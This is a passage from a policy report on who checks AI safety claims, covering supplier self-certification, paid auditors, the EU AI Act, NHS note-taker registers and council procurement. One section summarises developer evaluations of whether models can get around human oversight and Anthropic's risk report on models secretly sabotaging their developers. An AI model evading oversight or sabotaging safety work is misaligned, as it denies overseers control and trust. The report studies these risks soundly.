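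This answers much of Leveson's objection, provided someone other than the author raises the doubts. A supplier that writes its own defeaters can choose ones it knows how to refute, just as it can choose the rows in a risk table. Naming a challenger is not enough, since QinetiQ had that role on the Nimrod. Tim Kelly, one of the York engineers, has argued that a safety case needs someone skilled at writing it and someone skilled at attacking it. Haddon-Cave repeated his complaint that the attacker is too often missing.

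In practice, the two sides want much the same work done. Leveson would probably approve of the search for unread notes, and Bloomfield and Rushby would want the results in the file. The two sides disagree about whether to start from a claim of safety, and few experiments exist to settle the question. Leveson's advice is easier to follow for a customer who has been handed a supplier's draft, because her method can start with a blank sheet and a doctor who has used the tool, before anyone reads the supplier's argument.

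### What AI developers do with their own safety cases

The companies that make the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases for their own models. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a safety case based on what a model is unable to do. They gave models five tests of whether they could get around human oversight and eleven of whether they understood their own situation. They argued that a model that fails such tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. A later model may pass the tests, and the argument would not apply to it.

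Anthropic, which makes Claude, went further in inviting criticism. Its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) argued that the risk of its models' own misbehaviour contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. A separate team inside Anthropic reviewed the report, as did METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR read the unredacted version and agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. Anthropic published both reviews with the report. In early 2026 it changed its safety policy to require regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

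Outside review can come with conditions. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it relied partly on OpenAI's answers to questions about how the company had trained the model. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required approval of METR's published account. Readers should know about this requirement, though it does not make the account wrong.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes these habits more official. Companies that sign it write a safety report on each of their most capable models. They also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They send the full report to the EU's AI Office, so a council or hospital will not normally see it.

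Business customers can use very little of the evidence in these documents, which mostly cover catastrophes, such as a model sabotaging safety research or helping someone make a biological weapon. A doctor's surgery needs to know whether its AI note-taker will turn "no chest pain" into "chest pain", and an excellent sabotage report on the underlying model has no bearing on that. The model's developer may never have seen the note-taker, whose maker added its own instructions, templates and screens.

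The way Anthropic published its report is more useful to customers. A customer can ask a supplier who tried to find fault with its safety case, what that critic still disagreed with, and whether the critic saw anything the customer has not. Asking is free, and a supplier with no critic to name will have to say so. A surgery could not afford a review like METR's, but a hundred surgeries that use the same note-taker could share one, and each could then spend its time checking whether its doctors read the drafts.

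## What happens when firms certify themselves or pay their own checker?

Most suppliers of high-risk AI in Europe will be able to certify their own products before selling them, by comparing them with the rules and declaring that they comply. Where the EU's AI Act does require an outside checker, the supplier usually chooses and pays for one. A customer may well find one of these certificates attached to a prefilled assessment, and needs to know how far to trust it. There is little evidence from AI so far, but aircraft makers, polluting factories and companies that sell bonds have worked under similar arrangements for decades.

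### Who checks a high-risk system in Europe

The AI Act calls the check a conformity assessment. Who carries it out depends on what the system is for (European Commission, *Article 43*). The dates below come from the July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education, benefits and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
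| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official European standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever checks the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

The outside body is normally a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has authorised. Many are private companies.

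*Annex VI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out three steps for the provider's own check. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documents to judge whether the product complies, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match those documents. The documents must include test results, but nobody has to repeat the tests, and a company that makes CV-sorting software can complete the whole procedure in-house.

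A notified body can examine the training data, ask for further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unconvincing. The European Commission's *Annex 7* requires its certificate to give the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. A customer can tell which procedure the provider used from the CE mark, the symbol that shows a product meets EU rules. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark.

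Some providers will avoid even the self-check. A provider whose system falls under one of the listed uses can still decide that it poses no significant danger and is therefore not high-risk. The provider must register the system, record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request. The July amendment shortened the registration form. It also made clear that a manufacturer does not need an outside check merely because its product contains AI.

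The lawmakers gave a practical reason for this. According to the European Commission's *Recital 125*, professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but the risks of other AI systems were of a different kind, so self-assessment would be the general rule "at least in an initial phase". Finding enough certifiers has been slow, and when the Commission proposed changes to the Act in 2025, it listed delays in designating them among the problems.

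The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for the other listed uses. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm, but companies that assess themselves are unlikely to produce much evidence about this.

Official standards should make self-assessment less arbitrary. The first, described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers quality management. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A quality management system is a company's procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It can show that the company investigates complaints about its CV-sorting software, but not how often the software rejects good candidates.

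### What a note-taker needs to join the NHS register

In January 2026, NHS England announced a "self-certified registry" of 19 suppliers of AI note-takers in *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* and urged NHS organisations to use it. By 8 October, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers, including Beam, Accurx, Heidi and Tandem. Because Accurx's note-taker runs on Tandem's technology, the list contains fewer than 30 independent products.

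NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026), a notice to suppliers, explains how to apply. Among other things, the supplier sends in:

- a completed DTAC, the standard NHS questionnaire on the safety, security and data protection of digital tools
- proof that it has registered the product as a medical device in the lowest risk class
- a document on the product's accuracy, limits and bias
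- case studies or reports of benefits in the NHS
- videos of up to three minutes showing each feature
- a signed declaration about what the product can do

Staff at an NHS purchasing hub then carry out "preliminary completion checks", normally within two weeks. They watch the videos and give feedback, so a supplier cannot be accepted on a form alone. But the supplier records the videos, and the notice does not mention anyone measuring how often the product makes mistakes.

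The device registration was also weaker evidence than it sounds. In Britain, the manufacturer of a device in the lowest risk class generally declares that its own device meets the rules, so one self-declaration on the register was backed by another. In July 2026, the medicines regulator decided that some tools that only transcribe and summarise are not medical devices, as NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) explained to hospitals. In the current version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England expects registration only "as applicable".

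NHS England is open about these limits. The register's page states that "all assurance and decision-making sits with your local NHS organisation", and the guidance adds that NHS England endorses none of the suppliers. But the same guidance calls the register "an accepted list of suppliers", and the January announcement described the technology as producing accurate transcriptions "while ensuring data protection". A busy practice manager could easily mistake a listing for approval.

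The register is still useful because a surgery can now get a supplier's documents from one place instead of chasing the supplier for them. In the study by Oskrochi and colleagues, NHS organisations held the manufacturer's safety case for only about a quarter of the products they used. NHS England's clinical information chief called the register a "tactical response" to the technology's use in the NHS, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to launch national ambient voice technologies registry*. A health service can collect paperwork quickly.

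The guidance tells NHS organisations, as customers, to confirm that the product copes with different accents, and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A surgery that cites the register in its DPIA as evidence of accuracy is relying on a check that nobody has done.

### What Boeing's regulator did not see

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false readings from a single sensor activated flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up.

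The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had to approve the aircraft's design, but the law let it delegate much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Boeing still paid their salaries. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 of these Boeing employees, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an inquiry by aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions.

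MCAS began as a minor feature for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. FAA flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not, and were still relying on a description of the earlier, weaker version.

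The US House transport committee found evidence in Boeing's internal documents that the company had deliberately played down MCAS. Its final report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes a 2013 discussion in which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

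Boeing also relied on pilots as a safeguard. Its safety analysis assumed that they would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing never told the FAA about this, although some of the employees acting for the FAA knew. A supplier makes the same kind of assumption when it rates the risk of wrong summaries as "low" because a doctor will correct them.

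Those employees formally represented the regulator, but the company still decided their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

But the regulator also made serious mistakes. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. If FAA staff had done all the certification work themselves, they might have noticed the change to MCAS, but they would not necessarily have kept the aircraft from flying.

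Congress changed the system in December 2020 without abolishing delegation. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and interfering with those employees can lead to a fine. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA delegates work on critical features, it must also review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

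An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new structure left less room for interference with the employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough decisions. In 2019, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume for some of them, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. If inspectors keep finding more faults in the FAA's weeks than in Boeing's, the difference is probably due to who is inspecting.

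### Auditors whom the polluter hires

Even an outside checker may depend on the manufacturer. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone until regulators stopped it in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had certified the company's quality system for years, and the company hid the silicone before inspectors visited. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the law on medical devices did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test the products themselves unless they had evidence that something was wrong. EU law has since made surprise visits compulsory for such devices.

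The best evidence on paid checkers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to get regular environmental audits. Each factory chose its auditor, then negotiated and paid the fee. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state pollution board, which could close the factory or cut off its electricity and water. An auditor who reported high emissions could therefore expect to lose the customer.

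In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the board to test a different system over two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for the new ones. For the 233:

- each factory got a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing one
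- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, set well above what factories usually paid
- independent engineers went back to some of the same chimneys and pipes and measured them again
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more

The old system barely worked. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

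The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the worst polluters improved most. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a change of that size would make an average factory cleaner than about 58% of the others.

The trial cannot show which change made reporting more truthful, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The researchers did not just find more honest auditors, since some firms audited factories in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules. The bonus for accuracy started only in the second year, so comparing the years gives some indication of its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the engineers did come back.

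The repeat measurements were probably essential. Random assignment and central payment remove an auditor's reason to please the factory, but an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still save money by staying at home and inventing the readings. Extra visits from the regulator seem to have achieved much less. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists reported that they had more than doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories in Gujarat and that average pollution barely changed. The regulator was already using its own judgement to pursue the worst polluters.

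The same approach may not work as well for AI assessments. A second engineer can measure the true value of a smoke reading, and a transcription tool's error rate can be measured too, but a rating of "low" in a DPIA has no true value to check it against. Factories in Gujarat also had to worry about what the board would do with an honest report, whereas a customer that has already decided to buy may do nothing with one.

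The AI Act will use part of the Gujarat approach for a few systems. When a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model and needs an outside check, the Commission will generally be responsible for the check and will appoint the notified body that does it. The company still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the work immediately if the body does it badly, so the body's future income depends less on pleasing the company. Other providers that need a notified body can normally choose their own.

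Evidence from other countries suggests that Gujarat was not a special case. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. Who paid was not random, so the factories that paid may have been better run, but the difference is consistent with payment making auditors more lenient.

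### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A company that borrows by selling bonds usually gets a rating agency to grade how likely it is to repay. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of nearly 800 bonds from the 1970s. During those four years, when only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P rated the same bonds lower on average. Once S&P charged borrowers too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only where it could expect larger fees or where the borrower was weaker.

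The higher ratings went mainly to the bonds with the largest fees. Borrowers might have given S&P better information once they were its customers, which could justify some of them, but that wouldn't easily explain why the largest fees mattered most.

The consequences were much more serious when agencies rated bundles of home loans. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), agencies later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006. The commission blamed poor models and too few staff as well as pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings. House prices also fell across the country, which would have led even an honest agency to downgrade securities, so the 83% does not measure the effect of the conflict of interest.

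A checker paid by the people who rely on its assessments may improve the work of checkers paid by the firms they assess. Xia found in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (2014) that S&P's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, started covering the same companies. The Dutch assessments of Copilot are a rough equivalent, since the customers' own organisations commissioned them and Microsoft had to respond publicly.

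### New York's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a test of paid auditors for AI. Since July 2023, it has required employers in the city to have a bias audit from the past year before using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The city's rules require an independent auditor, someone able to exercise objective and impartial judgement. An auditor does not qualify if it:

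- has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship with the employer or the supplier during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit

These rules bar a supplier's staff and shareholders from auditing it. They still allow the supplier to pay an auditor that hopes to be hired again the next year, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

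The audit leaves less room for judgement than a DPIA. The auditor works out what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply, although it may be breaking separate laws against discrimination.

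Much depends on whose data the auditor uses. A supplier can buy one audit and let all its customers rely on it. If the audit uses other employers' records, a customer may rely on it only if it has contributed records of its own or has never used the tool. This saves money, but pooled results can hide a problem. Take two invented employers:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
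| Large employer | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 490 of 1,000 (49%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 0.96 |

The small employer can publish 0.96 and comply with the rule, although the tool is half as likely to select its female candidates as its male ones.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing doesn't use AI, has decided the law doesn't cover its AI, or is ignoring the law.

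*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports other difficulties, based on interviews with 16 people who work on these audits. Auditors struggled to get data from suppliers and employers, and there was wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The city had defined auditor independence but given auditors little power to obtain what they needed to audit independently.

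The city hardly enforced the law either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department. The department had received two complaints in two years. When the state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

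With enforcement that weak, skipping the audit can be rational. Fines start at $500 and can reach $1,500 a day, so a year of illegal use could cost at most about $546,500 for that one breach. If an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), an employer that cares only about money will buy one only if it sees more than a 3.7% chance of paying the full amount. There were two complaints in two years, so few employers would have put their chances that high. The New York record is therefore weak evidence of whether paid auditors give honest results, because so many employers could avoid hiring one.

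### The case for self-certification

Governments still use self-certification, for good reasons. The manufacturer's engineers usually know the product best. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that bringing all the delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even then, the FAA would have had to recruit many of them from the companies it regulates.

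US airlines have also had a very good safety record under delegation. From February 2009 to January 2025, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. The 737 MAX is an example of how delegation can fail, but one aircraft is not enough evidence that it usually does.

Speed also matters for AI, because suppliers change their models often and the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial change. If every change had to wait for a notified body, hospitals might have to keep using an older version with known faults. The cost would also burden small suppliers most, which might leave a council with little choice except Microsoft.

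The strongest defence of self-certification is that the company has to answer for its product afterwards. Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its mortgage ratings, and Moody's paid nearly $864 million two years later. Settlements this large give a careful company a reason to check its work, but these came years after the harm, and the companies had presumably known all along that they could be sued.

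Liability works best when the damage is obvious and people can trace it to its cause. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from both 737 MAX crashes and could see what MCAS had done. If a social care record contains a false sentence and the council has deleted the recording, no comparable evidence remains, and the family may never learn that software wrote the sentence. Even if they do, their claim will probably be against the council that signed the DPIA.

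## What would make an assessment independent enough?

Lawsuits come after the harm, so a customer needs to know before it buys whether it can trust whoever checked the supplier's claims. The customer learns little from the word "independent", because an assessor can run its own tests but depend on the supplier for next year's income, or have no ties to the supplier but no access to the system. Breaking independence into parts helps the customer decide which ones matter for a particular question.

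### The parts of independence

Software engineers have used independent checks for decades, mainly for spacecraft and weapons. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, a standard on checking software from the engineers' professional body, divides independence into three parts (IEEE, 2005). Technical independence means the people checking the software did not build it, form their own view of the problem and use their own tests. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and when, and can report without the developer's approval. Financial independence means the developer does not control their budget. IEEE has since published a newer edition (IEEE, 2025), but *SWE-141*, a page of NASA's software handbook, still defines the three parts in much the same way.

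An assessor of a finished AI product also needs access, competence and freedom to publish. The table gives an example of what goes wrong when each is missing. Most of the examples come from earlier sections.

| Part | What the assessor needs | What it looks like when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Its own methods and tests | A Canadian peer reviewer has only the supplier's summary of its bias tests |
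| Managerial | Its own choice of what to examine | A supplier pays for a check of data storage but not of accuracy |
| Financial | Pay, now and later, that does not depend on approval | Factories in Gujarat choose and pay their own pollution auditors |
| Access | The system, its data and the people who built it | Students can search New York employers' websites but not see their hiring tools |
| Competence | Knowledge of the technology and of the work it affects | QinetiQ sends an inadequately briefed representative to the Nimrod meeting |
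| Freedom to publish | The right to report bad news | OpenAI's staff must approve what METR publishes about GPT-5 |

An assessor can easily have one kind of independence and lack another, because different people control them. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a National Research Council report, describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The office had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme. But the programme provided some of the money for the office's checks, so the office was not financially independent of the people whose software it was checking.

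The law forbids a council from telling its data protection officer what to conclude. But the council decides how many staff the officer has, and few data protection officers can test an AI model themselves.

Some parts also conflict. The people who know a system best have usually worked with its makers. The US Air Force told the National Research Council that the further its checkers were from the developers, the longer their findings took to arrive. Its checkers still found errors others would have missed, and it believed their presence alone made developers more careful.

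### Limits on money and other work

The most detailed recent rules on conflicts of interest come from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who want outside auditors to examine the companies that make the most capable AI models. Most of their rules would suit a firm that checks benefits software just as well:

- the lead auditor owns no shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit discloses any they hold
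- the audit firm does not rely on one client for a large part of its income
- it keeps auditing strictly separate from consulting
- people wait before moving between the auditor and the company
- the auditor discloses its financial and advisory ties to the company

They also think that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this rule is not enough because the auditor may still hope for more work next year.

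According to Brundage and colleagues, regulators in other fields usually start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A strict limit at that level could hand AI assessments to large firms. If an assessment costs £15,000, an assessor that earns £100,000 a year would break a 10% limit with a single job, while an accounting firm that earns £10 million could do 66 jobs for the same supplier. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn of a similar shift to large firms in the audits that EU and UK law requires of online platforms. They fear that traditional auditors' standard methods, layers of subcontractors and tight deadlines will weaken the audits. A reasonable compromise might be to let new firms exceed the limit for a few years if they publish the percentage.

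Brundage and colleagues would prefer that audited companies not pay their auditors directly. The money could instead come from an insurer, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy or the businesses that use the AI. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they recommend no particular arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, and two for a company that insures AI risks, so they have an interest in a bigger market for audits.

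Insurers may be less useful to councils. A council's insurer pays when somebody makes a successful claim, so it has little reason to look for mistakes that the people affected will never discover.

### Who picks the auditor?

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, put more weight on how an audit system is organised. They compared American audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that a system needs independent selection and payment of auditors, clear standards, access to data and systems, and published results. Every system in their survey gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outsiders who examine AI products often lack.

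Their reason is that a company can undermine even a competent assessor. They cite HireVue, which hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit software it sells for assessing job candidates. HireVue controlled publication of the audit, and conflicting accounts of it followed. If somebody else assigns the auditor, the supplier cannot shop around for a lenient one. The reformed audits in Gujarat also used assigned auditors.

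For British councils, a joint purchasing body could keep a list of qualified assessors and pick one at random for each product. The list would have to be fairly long, and the assessor picked might not know the product's field. An expert on medical scans, for example, may know nothing about housing benefit.

Official assessors can also fail to test for important problems. The US standards agency regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether error rates differed between demographic groups. It did so only after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit, drew attention to the problem. It then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The agency had not looked for these differences earlier despite its expertise and independence from suppliers, which is a good reason not to let accreditation shut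 out journalists, academics and campaigners.

### Checking against fixed criteria

A rating of "low" gives an auditor nothing definite to check. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which a trained and accredited auditor decides whether a system meets published conditions. Each condition is clear enough for evidence to show whether the system meets it. The public sees at least part of the result. The company may pay for the audit, but only with strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

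A risk assessment for a fraud-detection tool could replace "the risk of wrongly accusing people is low" with "the tool flags no more than 25 of 500 honest claims that the council has chosen". The supplier and the council might still disagree about whether 25 is acceptable, but they would agree on whether the tool had met that limit.

Lam and colleagues distinguish an audit from an impact assessment, which is more open-ended and should identify risks that no existing criterion covers. An audit can therefore confirm parts of a DPIA but not replace it.

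Lam and colleagues also prefer auditors to examine the company's own tests instead of running new ones. This is cheaper, and they argue that an auditor who runs the tests is judging its own work. That is a fair point, but their approach leaves the choice of tests largely with the company. An auditor who read only Epic's own test report on its first sepsis model might well have been satisfied. Lam and colleagues accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. All six work for BABL AI, which audits hiring software under New York's law, so they know the practical problems well and also have a commercial interest in the method.

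### A committee that can say no

It is also possible to let the supplier write the assessment and give the decision to somebody else. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) describes such a process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned NHS collection of scans. A company that wanted the scans to develop its AI would have to:

1. think through the possible effects of its system and write them down
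2. discuss them in a workshop with patients and members of the public
3. submit the assessment to a committee that decides who gets the data
4. publish the assessment, and revise it as the system changes

The committee controls something the company wants, which gives the company a reason to answer properly. Its members do not need to write the assessment. Patients can raise problems the company has not thought of. The institute developed the process from a review of earlier research and twenty interviews, according to techUK's *Event round-up*.

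But the committee would mostly be reading the applicant's own account. It would have managerial independence but little technical independence unless somebody ran tests for it. Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias* reported a planned pilot on the imaging platform and an existing database of Covid chest scans. No results seem to have been published, so it is unclear whether such a committee would turn down a weak assessment from a company the NHS wanted to work with.

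A council could borrow the idea by making a contract conditional on a small panel's approval. The panel might include a welfare rights adviser, a statistician from another council and somebody who has claimed benefits. None of them would gain from the sale or be trying to meet the council's savings target.

### What the UK government plans

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to improve the firms that check AI for others. It lists more than 524 companies in the wider AI assurance market. Outside assessors are a fairly small part of that market, and the roadmap says the quality of what they sell is unclear.

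The government considered three ways to raise that quality: certifying individual assessors, certifying their methods, or having the national accreditation body approve whole firms. It chose to start by certifying assessors. Standards for AI are still developing, so certifying a method now might suggest that experts agree when they do not. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government cites a survey on a scheme for security products in which approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off.

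In June 2026, a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need and a map of the information they need from companies. The consortium, which includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the national standards body, has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. UKAS, the accreditation body, is separately preparing to accredit firms that certify how companies manage AI. The government also promised £11 million for new methods of assurance. But in September 2026, a year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* still listed the lack of an agreed skills framework and of a professional body among the sector's problems.

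These plans deal mainly with competence and access. The roadmap has no rules on who should choose or pay the assessor, although the code of ethics may cover conflicts of interest. The government presents the roadmap largely as a plan for economic growth, and a bigger market will not necessarily make assessors more independent.

### A council buys a fraud-detection tool

Suppose a council handles 10,000 claims a year for help with rent. A supplier offers software that gives each claim a risk score, so officers can investigate the highest-scoring claims. A wrong flag could delay money an honest family needs for rent. The supplier has sent a prefilled DPIA. The table divides up the main questions.

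| Question | Who drafts the answer | Who verifies it | Evidence needed | Is the supplier's word enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the data, and which other firms handle them? | Supplier | Council's data protection officer | List of subcontractors, and contract terms | Usually, if the contract makes it binding |
| What data did the supplier train the model on? | Supplier | Outside assessor, in confidence if necessary | Sources, dates and types of claim | Only as a starting point |
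| How often does it flag honest claimants? | Council, using the supplier's figures | Outside assessor | A test on claims the council has chosen and checked | No |
| Does it make more mistakes with some groups? | Council | Outside assessor | Error rates for each group | No |
| Do officers notice when a flag is wrong? | Council | Internal auditors | A sample of decisions, including some planted errors | No, the supplier cannot know |
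| Can claimants find out and object? | Council | Welfare rights advisers | Draft letters, and records of how long appeals take | No |
| What happens when the supplier changes the model? | Supplier | Council | Advance notice, and the same test run again | For the notice, but not for the effect |
| Would a simpler method do as well? | Council | Finance staff and councillors | A comparison with random checks and the existing rules | No |

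The supplier drafts three of the eight answers and provides facts for several others. Only the answer about where the data are can rest on the supplier's word alone, because a false answer would be easy to expose and would break the contract. The outside assessor verifies only three answers, which limits the cost.

Even when the council drafts the answer, somebody else needs to check it. Officers who have been promised a lighter workload may overestimate how often they will notice a wrong flag, and a manager who has promised savings may not look hard for a simpler method.

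The test of honest claims could mislead if it uses only past investigations. The council's records show fraud only where officers looked for it, and a model trained on similar records may have learned the officers' habits. The tool could then score well by repeating those habits. The assessor should also include claims chosen at random, and somebody has to check those properly.

An independent test takes time, particularly if it checks whether the tool treats groups differently. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants in one group and 10% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the test needs about 435 honest claims from each group. With 100 from each, the chance is only about one in four. If an officer takes half an hour to confirm that a claim is honest and costs £25 an hour, checking 870 claims comes to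 about £10,900. Ten councils sharing the work would pay about £1,090 each, though each would still need a smaller check on its own claimants.

A council with no budget for this can do some of it more cheaply. IEEE suggests that people who want to reuse finished software without seeing how the developer built it can run test cases and check the output, ask existing users how it performs, or compare it with the system they already have, an approach IEEE describes as inexpensive. They can also read the developer's test results, but IEEE notes that this is not a fully independent check. The council could run last year's claims through the tool and compare its choices with the officers'. The comparison would not include fraud that officers missed, but it would show whom the tool would have flagged that the officers did not.

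### Measures that cost almost nothing

The simplest improvement that needs no assessor is to record who wrote each answer. In the fraud example, an entry could read: "Wrongly flags 4% of honest claims. Written by the supplier, from its own test of version 3.1 in March 2026. Not checked by the council." This is one line longer than "High accuracy, risk low", and a manager who reads it knows what to ask next.

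A "not checked" label will not correct a false figure, and a hurried manager may ignore it. But the manager would still be signing a page with that label on it, which is harder to explain to a regulator than signing a page without one.

The form should also allow "unknown" as an answer, separate from "low". Canada's questionnaire does not distinguish the two. A council that does not record claimants' ethnicity, for example, may be unable to compare error rates between ethnic groups. It should write "unknown" and name the manager who has agreed to go ahead anyway, or who will find out by a certain date. If many answers are unknown, the council could start with a trial in which no flag affects anyone's money.

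Other measures cost just as little:

- the supplier leaves the risk ratings blank in its draft
- the cover states who paid the assessor, and how much
- the assessment names the version of the product and lapses when that version changes significantly

The last of these adapts a proposal from Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold. Otherwise, a council could still be relying on a test of version 3.1 when its officers are using version 5.

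### Cost, shortages and secrets

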